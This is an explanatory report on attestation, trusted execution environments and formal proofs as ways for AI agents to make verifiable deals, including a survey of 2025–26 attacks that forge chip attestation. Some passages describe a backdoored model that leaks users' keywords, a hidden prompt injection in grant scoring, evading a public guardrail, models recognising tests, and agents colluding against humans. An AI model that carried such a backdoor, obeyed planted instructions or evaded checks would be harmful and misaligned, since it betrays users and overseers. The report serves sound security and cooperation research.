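A machine may run exactly the agreed program, compiled from source that everyone has read, and still misbehave because the program has a bug. The trusted computing base has bugs too. Caliptra is an open-source design for a chip's root of trust. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that an AI review found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. Measurements of anything loaded afterwards would then be unreliable.

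The same research tested how well AI models find such errors, using 21 known bugs in four widely used programs. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone, but 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code should obey. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 without that help. Memory may have contributed, since Mythos 5.2 found only five of the nine bugs that no model recalled from training. AI review makes flaws harder to hide, but code that passes may still contain some.

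Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every input the rule covers. Until recently, this took experts years for a single program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from a Google project that tests software for bugs.

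RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes how Claude turned existing tests into mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points (places where other programs call a library) would not cause failures under specified conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them line by line. The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one that took an input of almost 64 megabytes to trigger.

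The proofs are especially useful for attestation because they are about compiled code. A verifier can compare an attested hash with the hash of the exact binary that a proof describes, so it doesn't have to trust the compiler.

However, these proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux. The main data-centre TEEs use Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which have different instruction sets. The proved properties are also modest. A program that never crashes may still be hostile, and DefectBot would pass such a test. Supporting cooperation would require stating and proving a rule about what the program does to the other side.

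### Why neural networks are the hard case

A chip can hash a neural network's weights as easily as any other file, but it is hard to infer from the weights how the network will behave. In ordinary code, a rule such as "wait for approval before sending the order" appears as a condition in the program, so a proof can cover it. The code that runs a language model is mostly multiplication and addition, and it may be identical for a cooperative model and a treacherous one. The two models differ in their weights, which are billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule that a person could look up.

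A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and "negotiates honestly" has no mathematical definition, unlike "does not crash". Testing every input is infeasible, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens. A DupocBot facing an agent that runs on such a model would probably find no proof of cooperation, and so defect.

Hess and colleagues describe an attack that needs no malicious code. In their example, engineers train a model to add many invisible characters to its reply whenever a message contains certain keywords. The reply is encrypted, but anyone watching the network can see that it is unusually long, which helps the engineers single out the users who wrote those words. Every measurement still matches the log, which holds only a hash of the weights because Meta keeps the weights private. Even a reviewer who had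 the weights would struggle to guess the keywords. Meta considered the attack sophisticated and the leak minimal, and had not fixed the problem when the audit ended.

Attestation also doesn't rule out manipulation through the model's input, because a language model may treat text it reads as instructions. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. An applicant could hide an instruction to award the maximum score in white text on a white page. Attestation would still correctly confirm that the agreed model had applied the agreed scoring rules to the document. Bicakci's design removes hidden text, records what it removed, and signs hashes of both the original and the cleaned document. These records provide evidence for an appeal, but Bicakci does not expect the design to catch every attempt. When two AI agents negotiate, each side's messages become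 input to the other's model, so both face this risk.

### Attesting the result of a test

If nobody can prove how a model will behave, a developer can at least attest to how it behaved in a test. Duddu and colleagues proposed doing so in 2024 with verifiable property cards, which certify a figure such as a model's accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues followed in 2025 with attestable audits, which do the same for safety tests. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* summarises both and sets out the method behind property cards. For a safety test, it could work like this:

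1. A TEE loads and measures a public test program.
2. The developer supplies the model's weights as a secret input. The program hashes them, asks the model the test questions and calculates a score.
3. The TEE signs a report that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the questions, the score and the weights' hash.
4. Later, when the developer offers the model as a service, the service attests that it has loaded weights with the same hash.

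The verifier learns that a particular model got a particular score, without having to see the weights or trust whoever ran the test. This is useful when a developer might otherwise invent the score or test one model and sell another.

But the report proves only that this run took place, and the developer may have discarded others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An auditor can prevent this by choosing new questions and allowing a single attempt.

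The score is also based on only a sample of the model's behaviour. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. An agent that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost 3,000 times daily. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test questions and that the model does not recognise tests. A rival looking for weaknesses would send very different requests. Any update to the weights also changes their hash, so each new version needs a new test.

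### Attesting a filter around the model

*Proof-of-Guardrail* (released in March 2026) attests to a filter around the agent, not the agent itself. The system is for users of an online agent whose developer claims to run a certain safety filter, or guardrail, but will not reveal the agent's design. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail's code and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE measures this wrapper, which then loads the private agent. With each reply, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the reply.

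The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's servers. The check caught all 210 of their attempts to change a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation, or the reply after signing. Producing replies and running the guardrail took 25–38% longer with a TEE than without one, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The TEE needed a larger machine that cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

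The guardrail's accuracy was a bigger problem than its speed or cost. One version used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it labelled unsafe were safe. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error into one number where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 on unsafe content and 0.88 on safe content. A valid attestation would therefore confirm that the filter had run even when it had mislabelled the content.

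If the only safeguard were a filter that misses 46% of attempts, a cheat would average 1 + 4 × 0.46 = 2.84 with the standard payoffs, just below the 3 for cooperating. A determined cheat could do much better, because the guardrail's code is public and a malicious developer can practise on a private copy until an attack gets through. For this reason, *Proof-of-Guardrail* warns against presenting the system as proof of safety.

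In the experiment, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the attestation covered the request but not the model that answered. A verifier would have to trust that company unless the model ran inside the TEE. The private agent might also run commands that disable the guardrail. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that developers supply only written instructions for the agent, and no code.

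### Limits that require no judgement

A wrapper is more reliable when it enforces a simple limit than when it has to judge what a text means. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company, and its wrapper refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $1,000. The wrapper only has to add up payments and compare two numbers, so someone could prove that its code enforces the limit for every possible output of the model. In the military example, a wrapper could hold every attack order until it receives a valid signature from an approved key.

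Such wrappers also make program equilibrium more realistic for agents that run on neural networks. If the wrapper makes the final choice between cooperating and defecting, the other side needs a proof only about the wrapper. The model can still handle the parts of the negotiation that need judgement. The proof covers only actions that must pass through the wrapper, so it does not stop the owner from acting outside the wrapper or running another model on a different machine.

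For an agent that runs on a neural network, attestation can currently prove its exact identity, its score on a stated test, and the presence of a fixed filter or limit around it. Identity is enough for a CliqueBot, which cooperates only with a program it already knows. A party that meets an unfamiliar model must either rely on test scores and filters, which can fail in situations nobody tested, or restrict the model to actions that a simple limit can control.

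## How could AI agents use attestation to make binding deals?

Two AI agents can make a deal without either one verifying the other. They agree on a small separate program, have it run in a TEE, and let it settle the terms and carry them out. Each side then needs to verify only that program, which can be short enough to read and to prove properties of.

### One deal, step by step

Suppose a weather company's agent is selling a file of sensor readings to a shipping firm's agent. The seller will accept $60,000 or more, and the buyer will pay up to $90,000. Neither wants to name its limit first, because the other would then push the price to that limit.

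1. The agents agree on a short program. It takes the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest. If they overlap, it sets a price halfway between them. Otherwise, it reports "no deal".
2. Each agent reads the source code, compiles it and notes the hash of the result.
3. A cloud company starts the program in a TEE. Each agent sends a nonce and checks that the attested measurement matches its hash.
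4. Inside the TEE, the program generates the key to a new digital-currency account. The buyer pays in $100,000, since a deposit of exactly $90,000 would reveal its limit. The seller uploads the file.
5. Each agent sends its limit over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
6. The program sets the price at $75,000, pays the seller, returns $25,000 to the buyer and releases the file. If the limits had not overlapped, it would have returned the whole deposit and erased the file and both limits.

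Only the verdict leaves the TEE, but it can still reveal a secret. The buyer knows its own limit and the price, so it can work out that the seller would have taken $60,000. The halfway rule also rewards lying. If the buyer claims a limit of $70,000, it pays only $65,000, though it loses the deal if the seller's minimum is higher than $70,000.

The agents could instead agree on a program that tests a single price of $75,000 and reports whether both accept it. Neither would then gain by lying, but they would miss some good deals, for example if the seller's minimum were $80,000. Attestation establishes that the program follows its rule, but the parties still have to choose a rule that works when people lie. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that users of such mechanisms often misreport their inputs.

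### Why the agents can keep their own code private

Real agents may refuse to show each other their code for privacy or commercial reasons, as Sun and colleagues point out, and a rival could search the code for weaknesses. In the deal above, the seller never learns how the buyer arrived at $90,000 and doesn't need to, so the buyer's agent could be a language model or a person. Both players have in effect submitted the same program, and the attestation makes the comparison CliqueBot would make.

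Some deals need discussion, so the agents themselves have to run inside the TEE. The agents can still stay private if a public program loads them as secret inputs, as the wrapper in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* does.

The usual alternative is a trusted mediator, such as a company that sees both limits and announces the price. Sun and colleagues argue that a mediator can take a bribe to misreport with little risk, because no single agent has enough information to prove it. They compare this with blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The operators who order the transactions can see other people's trades first and profit by inserting their own. With an attested program, the agents rely on the hardware instead of a mediator's honesty.

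### What makes the verdict binding

If the buyer's money had stayed in the buyer's own bank account, the buyer could have ignored the fair price the program calculated. An exchange like this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means handing over what you promised. Once the program holds both the money and the file, nobody can get 5 by taking one and keeping the other. Either both sides exchange and get 3 each, or both take back what they brought and get 1 each.

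This works only if the program has exclusive control. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2024) uses a technique called key encumbrance, in which a program inside a TEE generates a secret key and never shows it to anyone. A key that the owner created and uploaded would not be enough, because the owner could have kept a copy. People can ask the program for signatures, but it signs only what an agreed policy allows. The policy is a function Γ(P, m, st), which equals 1 if person P may get a signature on message m when the system is in state st, and 0 otherwise. For example, after both sides have accepted, Γ would be 1 for the seller's request for $75,000 and 0 for the buyer's request to take back the full deposit.

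Even with exclusive control of the key, whoever runs the machine has other ways to interfere:

- **Switching it off.** Attestation doesn't oblige anyone to keep a machine running. The deal needs a deadline after which the deposit returns by another route. Austgen and colleagues designed their system to survive the failure of the service it runs on.
- **Running it again.** An operator may save the TEE's encrypted state and restore it later, which is known as a rollback attack. Rerunning the fixed-price program at other prices would then locate a rival's limit to within $1,000, anywhere between zero and $1 million, in ten answers. To prevent this, the program needs a record of past runs that the operator cannot reset.
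- **Acting elsewhere.** The weather company could sell another copy of its file to a competitor an hour later.

Partial control may not be enough. Suppose a party can try to take back its asset during the exchange, succeeding with probability q and getting 5 if it does. If a failed attempt carries no penalty, the exchange goes ahead and the party still gets 3, so even a tiny q makes trying worthwhile. The program could deter this by keeping a fine f whenever an attempt fails. Trying then gives 5q + (3 − f)(1 − q) on average, which is no better than 3 if f is at least 2q/(1 − q). With q = 0.2, the fine must be at least 0.5.

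Some assets allow more exclusive control than others. Austgen and colleagues note that a secret key gives complete control of a blockchain asset, whereas ordinary web services have looser forms of control such as password resets. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* demonstrated an AI agent in a TEE that had sole control of an account on X and could send and receive the currency ether. But X could still suspend the account or give someone else access to it.

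Key encumbrance can also bind people to harmful deals. Austgen and colleagues built a system for buying votes in online organisations. A voter rents out a key, and the program stops the voter from overriding the buyer's choice. They point to a countermeasure called complete knowledge, a proof that one person knows a key and can use it without restrictions. An organisation could demand this proof before it accepts a vote.

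### Which promises a program can keep

| Promise | What the program has to control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To pay | Money deposited in advance | The money is unavailable until the deal ends |
| To hand over data | The file, or the key that decrypts it | The data may be false, and the seller may keep a copy |
| To forget data if a deal fails | Every copy the other side has received | The verdict may reveal part of the secret |
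| To limit the use of an account | The password and every way of resetting it | The company that runs the account can intervene |
| To act, or not to act, in the physical world | Nothing covers this directly | A deposit can penalise a breach but not prevent it |

For the last kind of promise, the deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it. With the standard payoffs, breaking a promise to a cooperating partner gains T − R = 2. If others detect a breach with probability d, the deposit has to be at least 2/d, which is 4 when they detect half of all breaches and 40 when they detect one in twenty. Somebody also has to report breaches to the program, and those reports may be false.

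*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends the idea from a single exchange to a longer job. The agent doing the work runs inside an attested program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents and is the agent's only connection to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must give the Airlock a proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock only checks that proof.

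In one worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or higher, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel is rated 5 and there is no valid proof that it meets the family's terms. The agent then receives an email telling it to send the passport to a different address, and that attempt fails for the same reason. The Airlock does not have to detect the conflict of interest or the trick. When the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves this and collects the fee without the family's approval. If it has not done so within 30 days, the family gets a refund.

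The guarantees hold for any agent, even a malicious one, and Ciliberto and colleagues checked proofs of them in Lean. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software, its proof checker and the descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool wrongly records a room as reserved, the agency could collect its fee even though the family has no room. So far, the system covers only one agent under one contract.

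### Showing a secret to a buyer who cannot keep it

Buyers want to inspect an idea before paying for it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the 1960s. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

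Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with investment but only $4 million if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the investor could copy whatever the inventor disclosed, so the inventor discloses nothing and gets $4 million, while the investor gets nothing. In the TEE, the agents can split the $6 million gain equally, so the investor pays $7 million and keeps $3 million. In general, if the inventor can obtain a fraction α of the full value alone, the price is (1 + α)/2 of that value. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, provided the agents act faithfully and the TEE is secure enough.

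They also estimate how valuable a secret TEEs can protect. Several TEE providers hold shares of the secret, and it takes k of them to reconstruct it. If each has an independent probability p of getting caught, and discovery costs each colluding provider C, collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and C = $10 million, a single provider can protect a secret worth $2.5 million, and three providers can protect one worth about $28.6 million. This assumes that providers fear punishment and that no single flaw breaks all their chips.

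A spending limit can also reduce the losses from an agent's mistakes. In one example, inventions are worth between 0 and 1, the price should be 60% of the value, and the inventor's agent rejects anything lower. Without a limit, the investor loses money on average once its agent's offers can be wrong by more than 0.4 in either direction. A limit raises that threshold to 0.6.

A zero-knowledge proof could establish facts about an invention without a TEE, but Stephenson and colleagues see two problems. First, the buyer may not know which facts to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift might accept a proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds, then discover that it is an elephant. Second, the proof itself can reveal valuable information. During the Second World War, merely learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival bomb programmes.

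Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study other uses for a commitment to forget. An auctioneer who verifiably forgets the losing bids cannot exploit them later. A negotiator who forgets earlier offers cannot build a reputation for stubbornness that might delay agreement. In their model, the other players can see that the forgetting has happened. Attestation could show them this for a program in a TEE, but it could not show that no one has kept a copy of the secret elsewhere.

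### How language models behave as negotiators

The theory assumes that an agent will speak freely once it knows it is in a secure place. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models acting for inventors. Each model answered an investor's questions about ten inventions in four situations, five times per combination, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything).

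| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no means of checking | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed, but a pass had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o disclosed 71% less than it had with no check. On average, an unsupported claim of security raised disclosure about six times as much as the passing check added. The test involved no TEE, and the check only returned "true" or "false". Newer models may respond differently, but the results suggest that ordinary code, rather than the model, should verify the attestation and release a secret only after a pass.

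The same researchers had earlier run a trial using the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. They expected confidential negotiation to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

A language model could also act as the mediator. Suppose three AI companies would each pause training if the other two did, but none wants to admit it first. Each could send its conditions in plain language to a model in a TEE, which would report only whether a joint pause satisfied all three. If the answer were no, a willing company would not learn which rival had objected. Attestation could confirm that the agreed model had received the agreed instructions, but it could not show that the model was impartial or rule out a manipulative instruction hidden in a company's submission. A "yes" would not bind the companies either, because the program would not control their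 computers.

Ciliberto and colleagues give a model a narrower role: in the travel contract, it rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the parties agree in advance to accept its rating. The Airlock records the rating, so the agent cannot keep asking the model until it gets a better one.

ARIA, which funded Bottazzi and Park's experiment, plans to test agents under harsher conditions. Its Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million and will open an "Arena" in Britain where AI agents run small businesses, trade and pay each other. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA expects to launch the Arena in early 2027, instead of the third quarter of 2026 as first planned. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists TEE sandboxes for agents among the tools. However, the programme's founding plan includes commitment devices among the important problems that ARIA does not expect to fund work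 on itself. In the same plan, ARIA warns that agents that learn cryptography might use it to collude against humans.

### Objections to automatic commitments

The 2020 essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to doubt that advanced AI systems will find it easy to make credible promises. If developers keep building them by training large networks, the systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They may be worse at trusting each other than people are, because humans share an evolutionary history and AI systems may have nothing comparable.

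A small attested negotiator avoids much of this problem because nobody has to understand the agents it acts for. The essay considers a similar idea, strategic delegation, and objects that a delegate as complex as its owner is no easier to trust. This objection applies to a language model acting as mediator, but much less to a program that compares two numbers.

The essay's objection to simple devices is harder to answer. Mechanisms that outsiders can fully understand may be too crude for most interesting contracts, and may respond badly to unforeseen events. Nuclear warning systems, for example, have come close to triggering launches because of unusual weather. Ciliberto and colleagues' design is more flexible, because the agent can change its plans as long as it can prove that each step keeps to the contract. But the parties still have to write down exactly what they want, and a more capable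 agent may notice a loophole the other side missed.

An agent may also have changed its surroundings before anyone inspected it, perhaps by hiding a copy of a file or giving orders to another system. Attestation of the negotiating agent's code would not reveal this.

Readers of the essay were more optimistic. One suggested that two networks could test each other by simulating chances to betray, although this fails if they recognise the tests. Another thought that examining a network might be easier than hiding intentions in one, and that an agent could commit in advance to using a particular network. Attestation would help with that commitment because it can identify which network is running.

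The essay also argues that elaborate verification may help cooperation more than extortion. Verifying a commitment takes effort from the recipient, and the target of a threat can refuse to make it. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since a target can understand one at a glance.

### Deals between humans and AI systems

A company might want to offer an AI system something in return for honest help, such as admitting that its goals differ from what its developers intended. The company's promise may be hard for the system to trust, because the company controls the hardware and everything the system reads, and the people who made the promise may leave. Bottazzi and Park gave their models a fabricated attestation result, and seven of the ten disclosed more when the result was "true". A developer could deceive its own system in the same way.

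The company could make its offer more credible by giving up control of what it has promised. It could deposit money with an attested program that runs on an outside party's machine and releases the money on stated conditions, and it could let independent experts inspect the program. The system would still have to learn of this through channels the company controls. It would also need a person or organisation to act for it in a dispute, since, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, the law does not generally recognise AI agents as legal persons. A promise to preserve the system's weights is fairly easy to support, because an outside party can store a copy, but a promise never to retrain the system is much harder to support, because the company can keep its own copy and retrain that.

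## How well do secure chips resist the people who own them?

A deal that relies on attestation assumes that a chip's owner cannot make the chip sign a false statement. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight findings that break or sidestep this assumption on current server hardware. In most of them, the attacker is whoever runs the machine.

An owner controls the machine's software, including the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines) and the firmware that starts the computer. The owner can also open the case and insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The table lists the main findings.

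| Finding | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, control of the software, under $1,000 of equipment | Extracted an Intel attestation key, which can sign false reports |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Changed what programs did inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware | Read and changed protected memory, and forged AMD reports |
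| Milan key extraction, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and stored firmware | Extracted the secret from which an AMD chip derives its signing keys |
| Relay attacks, July 2026 | A compromised machine and a way to redirect connections to it | Diverted data meant for a machine that had passed attestation |
| DDRop, September 2026 | One short visit, control of the software, $159 in parts | Forged Intel TDX reports |
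| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory, and forged AMD reports |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Read a secret key from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

### Weaknesses in encrypted memory

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts everything it writes there. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the connection between the processor and the memory cannot decrypt a value but can see when it repeats. Suppose a program writes "yes" or "no" to one address every day, and the encrypted values are 7F, 7F, 3A and 7F. The observer can tell that the third answer was different from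 the others, and anyone who learns any one answer knows all four.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such repetitions to attack the Intel software that attestation depends on. For each signature, this software generates a secret number, which determines which values it looks up in a table. The researchers recovered this number by matching encrypted values, then used it to calculate the signing key from a single signature. The machine had all of Intel's updates and counted as fully trusted.

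Whoever holds the key can also sign a report for any other computer, even one without a TEE. Chuang and colleagues used this to run AI software unprotected while presenting an Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer. Deriving the GPU's nonce from the CPU's would not prevent this, because someone who can forge the CPU's report can also pass the right nonce to a distant GPU.

Compromising a single machine can expose a whole network. Secret, a blockchain system worth about $57 million at the time, gave every machine that ran it the same master key, and the researchers obtained that key by attacking one machine. They also extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

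An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They describe deterministic encryption as a step back from the encryption in Intel's earlier chips for personal computers. Deterministic encryption came with a change that raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and large AI models need far more than 512 megabytes.

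The other weakness is that the processor cannot check whether data in memory is current. Suppose a program changes a setting from "no approval needed" to "approval needed". If the new value never reaches the memory module, the old one stays there and decrypts normally, and the program continues without asking for approval. The interposer built in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) blocks chosen writes in this way. Someone has to visit the machine once to install it, and the rest of the attack uses only software. The $159 figure is the cost per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research, but the designs are now public.

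On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine containing code of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report with the false measurement. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. TDX has a stricter memory mode that prevents interference with other people's virtual machines, but it does not stop attackers from forging the measurements of their own machines, which would let a player in a program game run one program while claiming to run another.

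These attacks have quickly become more powerful. SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that the researchers who built Battering RAM, an interposer for the older DDR4 memory, predicted that a more advanced device might work on its successor, DDR5. DDRop did so less than a year later. It was the first interposer to interfere with DDR5 memory instead of only observing it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

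### Flaws inside the processor

Software attacks don't require physical access, so an owner could use them across a whole data centre at once. Several of them exploit the way AMD's processors start up. During startup, a small secure processor inside the main chip fills in a table that records which software owns each page of memory and which software may change it. The table's own entries prevent the hypervisor from rewriting it.

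The secure processor fills in the table by sending data through the chip's internal network. Startup firmware from the circuit board's maker configures part of that network. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, so the secure processor has to check that the configuration is safe.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that the checks were incomplete. The secure processor did not confirm that the firmware had locked the network's settings. The network also applied routing rules for devices to data the secure processor was sending to memory. With malicious firmware, the researchers diverted that data, so the table kept contents they had chosen. The secure processor still reported that everything had started correctly.

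The attackers could then replace a malicious virtual machine's measurement with that of an honest one, which worked every time. They could also turn on debugging after a virtual machine had passed attestation. Each attempt at this had a 50% chance of success, and across 1,006 trials, succeeding took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The victim could not detect the failed attempts.

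AMD fixed these flaws, but the same part of the chip had others. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, made the secure processor write data that an attacker had chosen. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that diverts the secure processor's data to a device the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card because it could return the expected values if the secure processor checked them (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). The attack on debugging worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested one recent chip and considers two older generations potentially vulnerable.

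The trusted computing base also includes features that exist only to make the processor faster. *StackWarp* (2026) exploits one that speeds up access to a program's stack, the memory where it keeps track of its current task. A hypervisor can use an undocumented setting to shift a protected program's position in its stack, which changes what the program does next. *StackWarp* used this to recover a private key and get past a password check. The attack does not change the program's code, so the original measurement would still be correct.

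*SKYFALL* exploits a shortcut that AMD processors use to guess where recently used data is. Different addresses can lead to the same guess, which lets a hypervisor read traces of data it should not see. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but only after modifying the test machine to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to advance the machine step by step, The Hacker News reports. If an operator could read a program's key to a deposit this way, the program would lose exclusive control of the money.

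Most of the software attacks are on AMD chips, but this is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues could not test whether their attack works on Intel because the relevant checks are secret. They note that Google's reviewers found no weaknesses to malicious startup firmware in Intel's TDX, but also said the lack of specifications and source code was a problem. AMD has published more of its code, which helped researchers find its mistakes.

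### Keys that a few companies control

A verifier also depends on keys that the chip makers hold. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's root key signs a key for each family of processors, which signs a certificate for each chip's key. AMD keeps the root key in dedicated secure hardware. A verifier has to trust that nobody steals it and that AMD never certifies a key that doesn't belong to a real chip. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so a Chinese verifier would also have to trust that the US government could not compel or persuade them to certify such a key.

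Each chip also holds its own secret, called the root seed. AMD's processors hash this seed repeatedly to produce a different signing key for each firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In a simplified example, version 10 might receive the seed after 245 hashes and version 12 after 243. Version 12's firmware can hash its value twice more to get version 10's, but version 10's firmware cannot reverse those hashes, so breaking into it should not reveal version 12's key.

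Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this protection on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw in the permanent startup code to run their own software on the secure processor. The chip prevented this software from reading the root seed but not from altering the fuses that store it, which let them work out the seed. With the seed, an attacker can compute the key for every firmware version, including future ones.

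AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that a 2021 fix made impossible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on that earlier flaw. The fix may reassure a company that keeps its own servers up to date, but it does not help a verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and sign reports that claim the newest version. Such a verifier would be wise to reject all reports from Milan chips.

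Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told AMD about both flaws before publishing. A government laboratory that found a similar flaw could keep it secret to use against a rival.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, an attacker uses genuine evidence from an honest machine to get a client to send its data to a compromised one. Putting the connection's key in the signed evidence should make this harder. But researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affects WhatsApp's Private Processing, among other systems.

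The underlying problem is that attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a TEE is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific chips they know are in one. Both measures would make interposer attacks harder. They work when the verifier trusts whoever guards the building. Two governments could agree on a list of approved chips, but each would still have physical access to the chips on its own territory.

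### What the chip makers promise to protect

A threat model describes which attackers a design is supposed to resist. In its response to TEE.fail, AMD says that physical attacks are outside the threat model for SEV-SNP and that it plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). After a previous attack, Intel said its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities" (reported in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*).

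This position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers, or one dishonest employee in a guarded building. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that technicians, suppliers and law enforcement may be able to get at a server. Chuang and colleagues found that the position suits blockchain networks even less, because some of them let anyone join with their own machine if it passes attestation. One of these, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month. A market in which strangers' AI agents trade would have the same problem, since each agent's owner may have the machine at home.

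In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside a laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a report signed with a stolen key looks valid to the verifier.

### Which flaws have fixes

AMD issues fixes for software attacks because its threat model includes a malicious hypervisor and malicious startup firmware. It released the main StackWarp updates in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The attack requires hyperthreading, which runs two tasks on one processor core, so operators can also block it by turning hyperthreading off. AMD has patched three generations of chips against Fabricked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.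 AMD lists updates for Mior and Skyfall dated August 2026, but it planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

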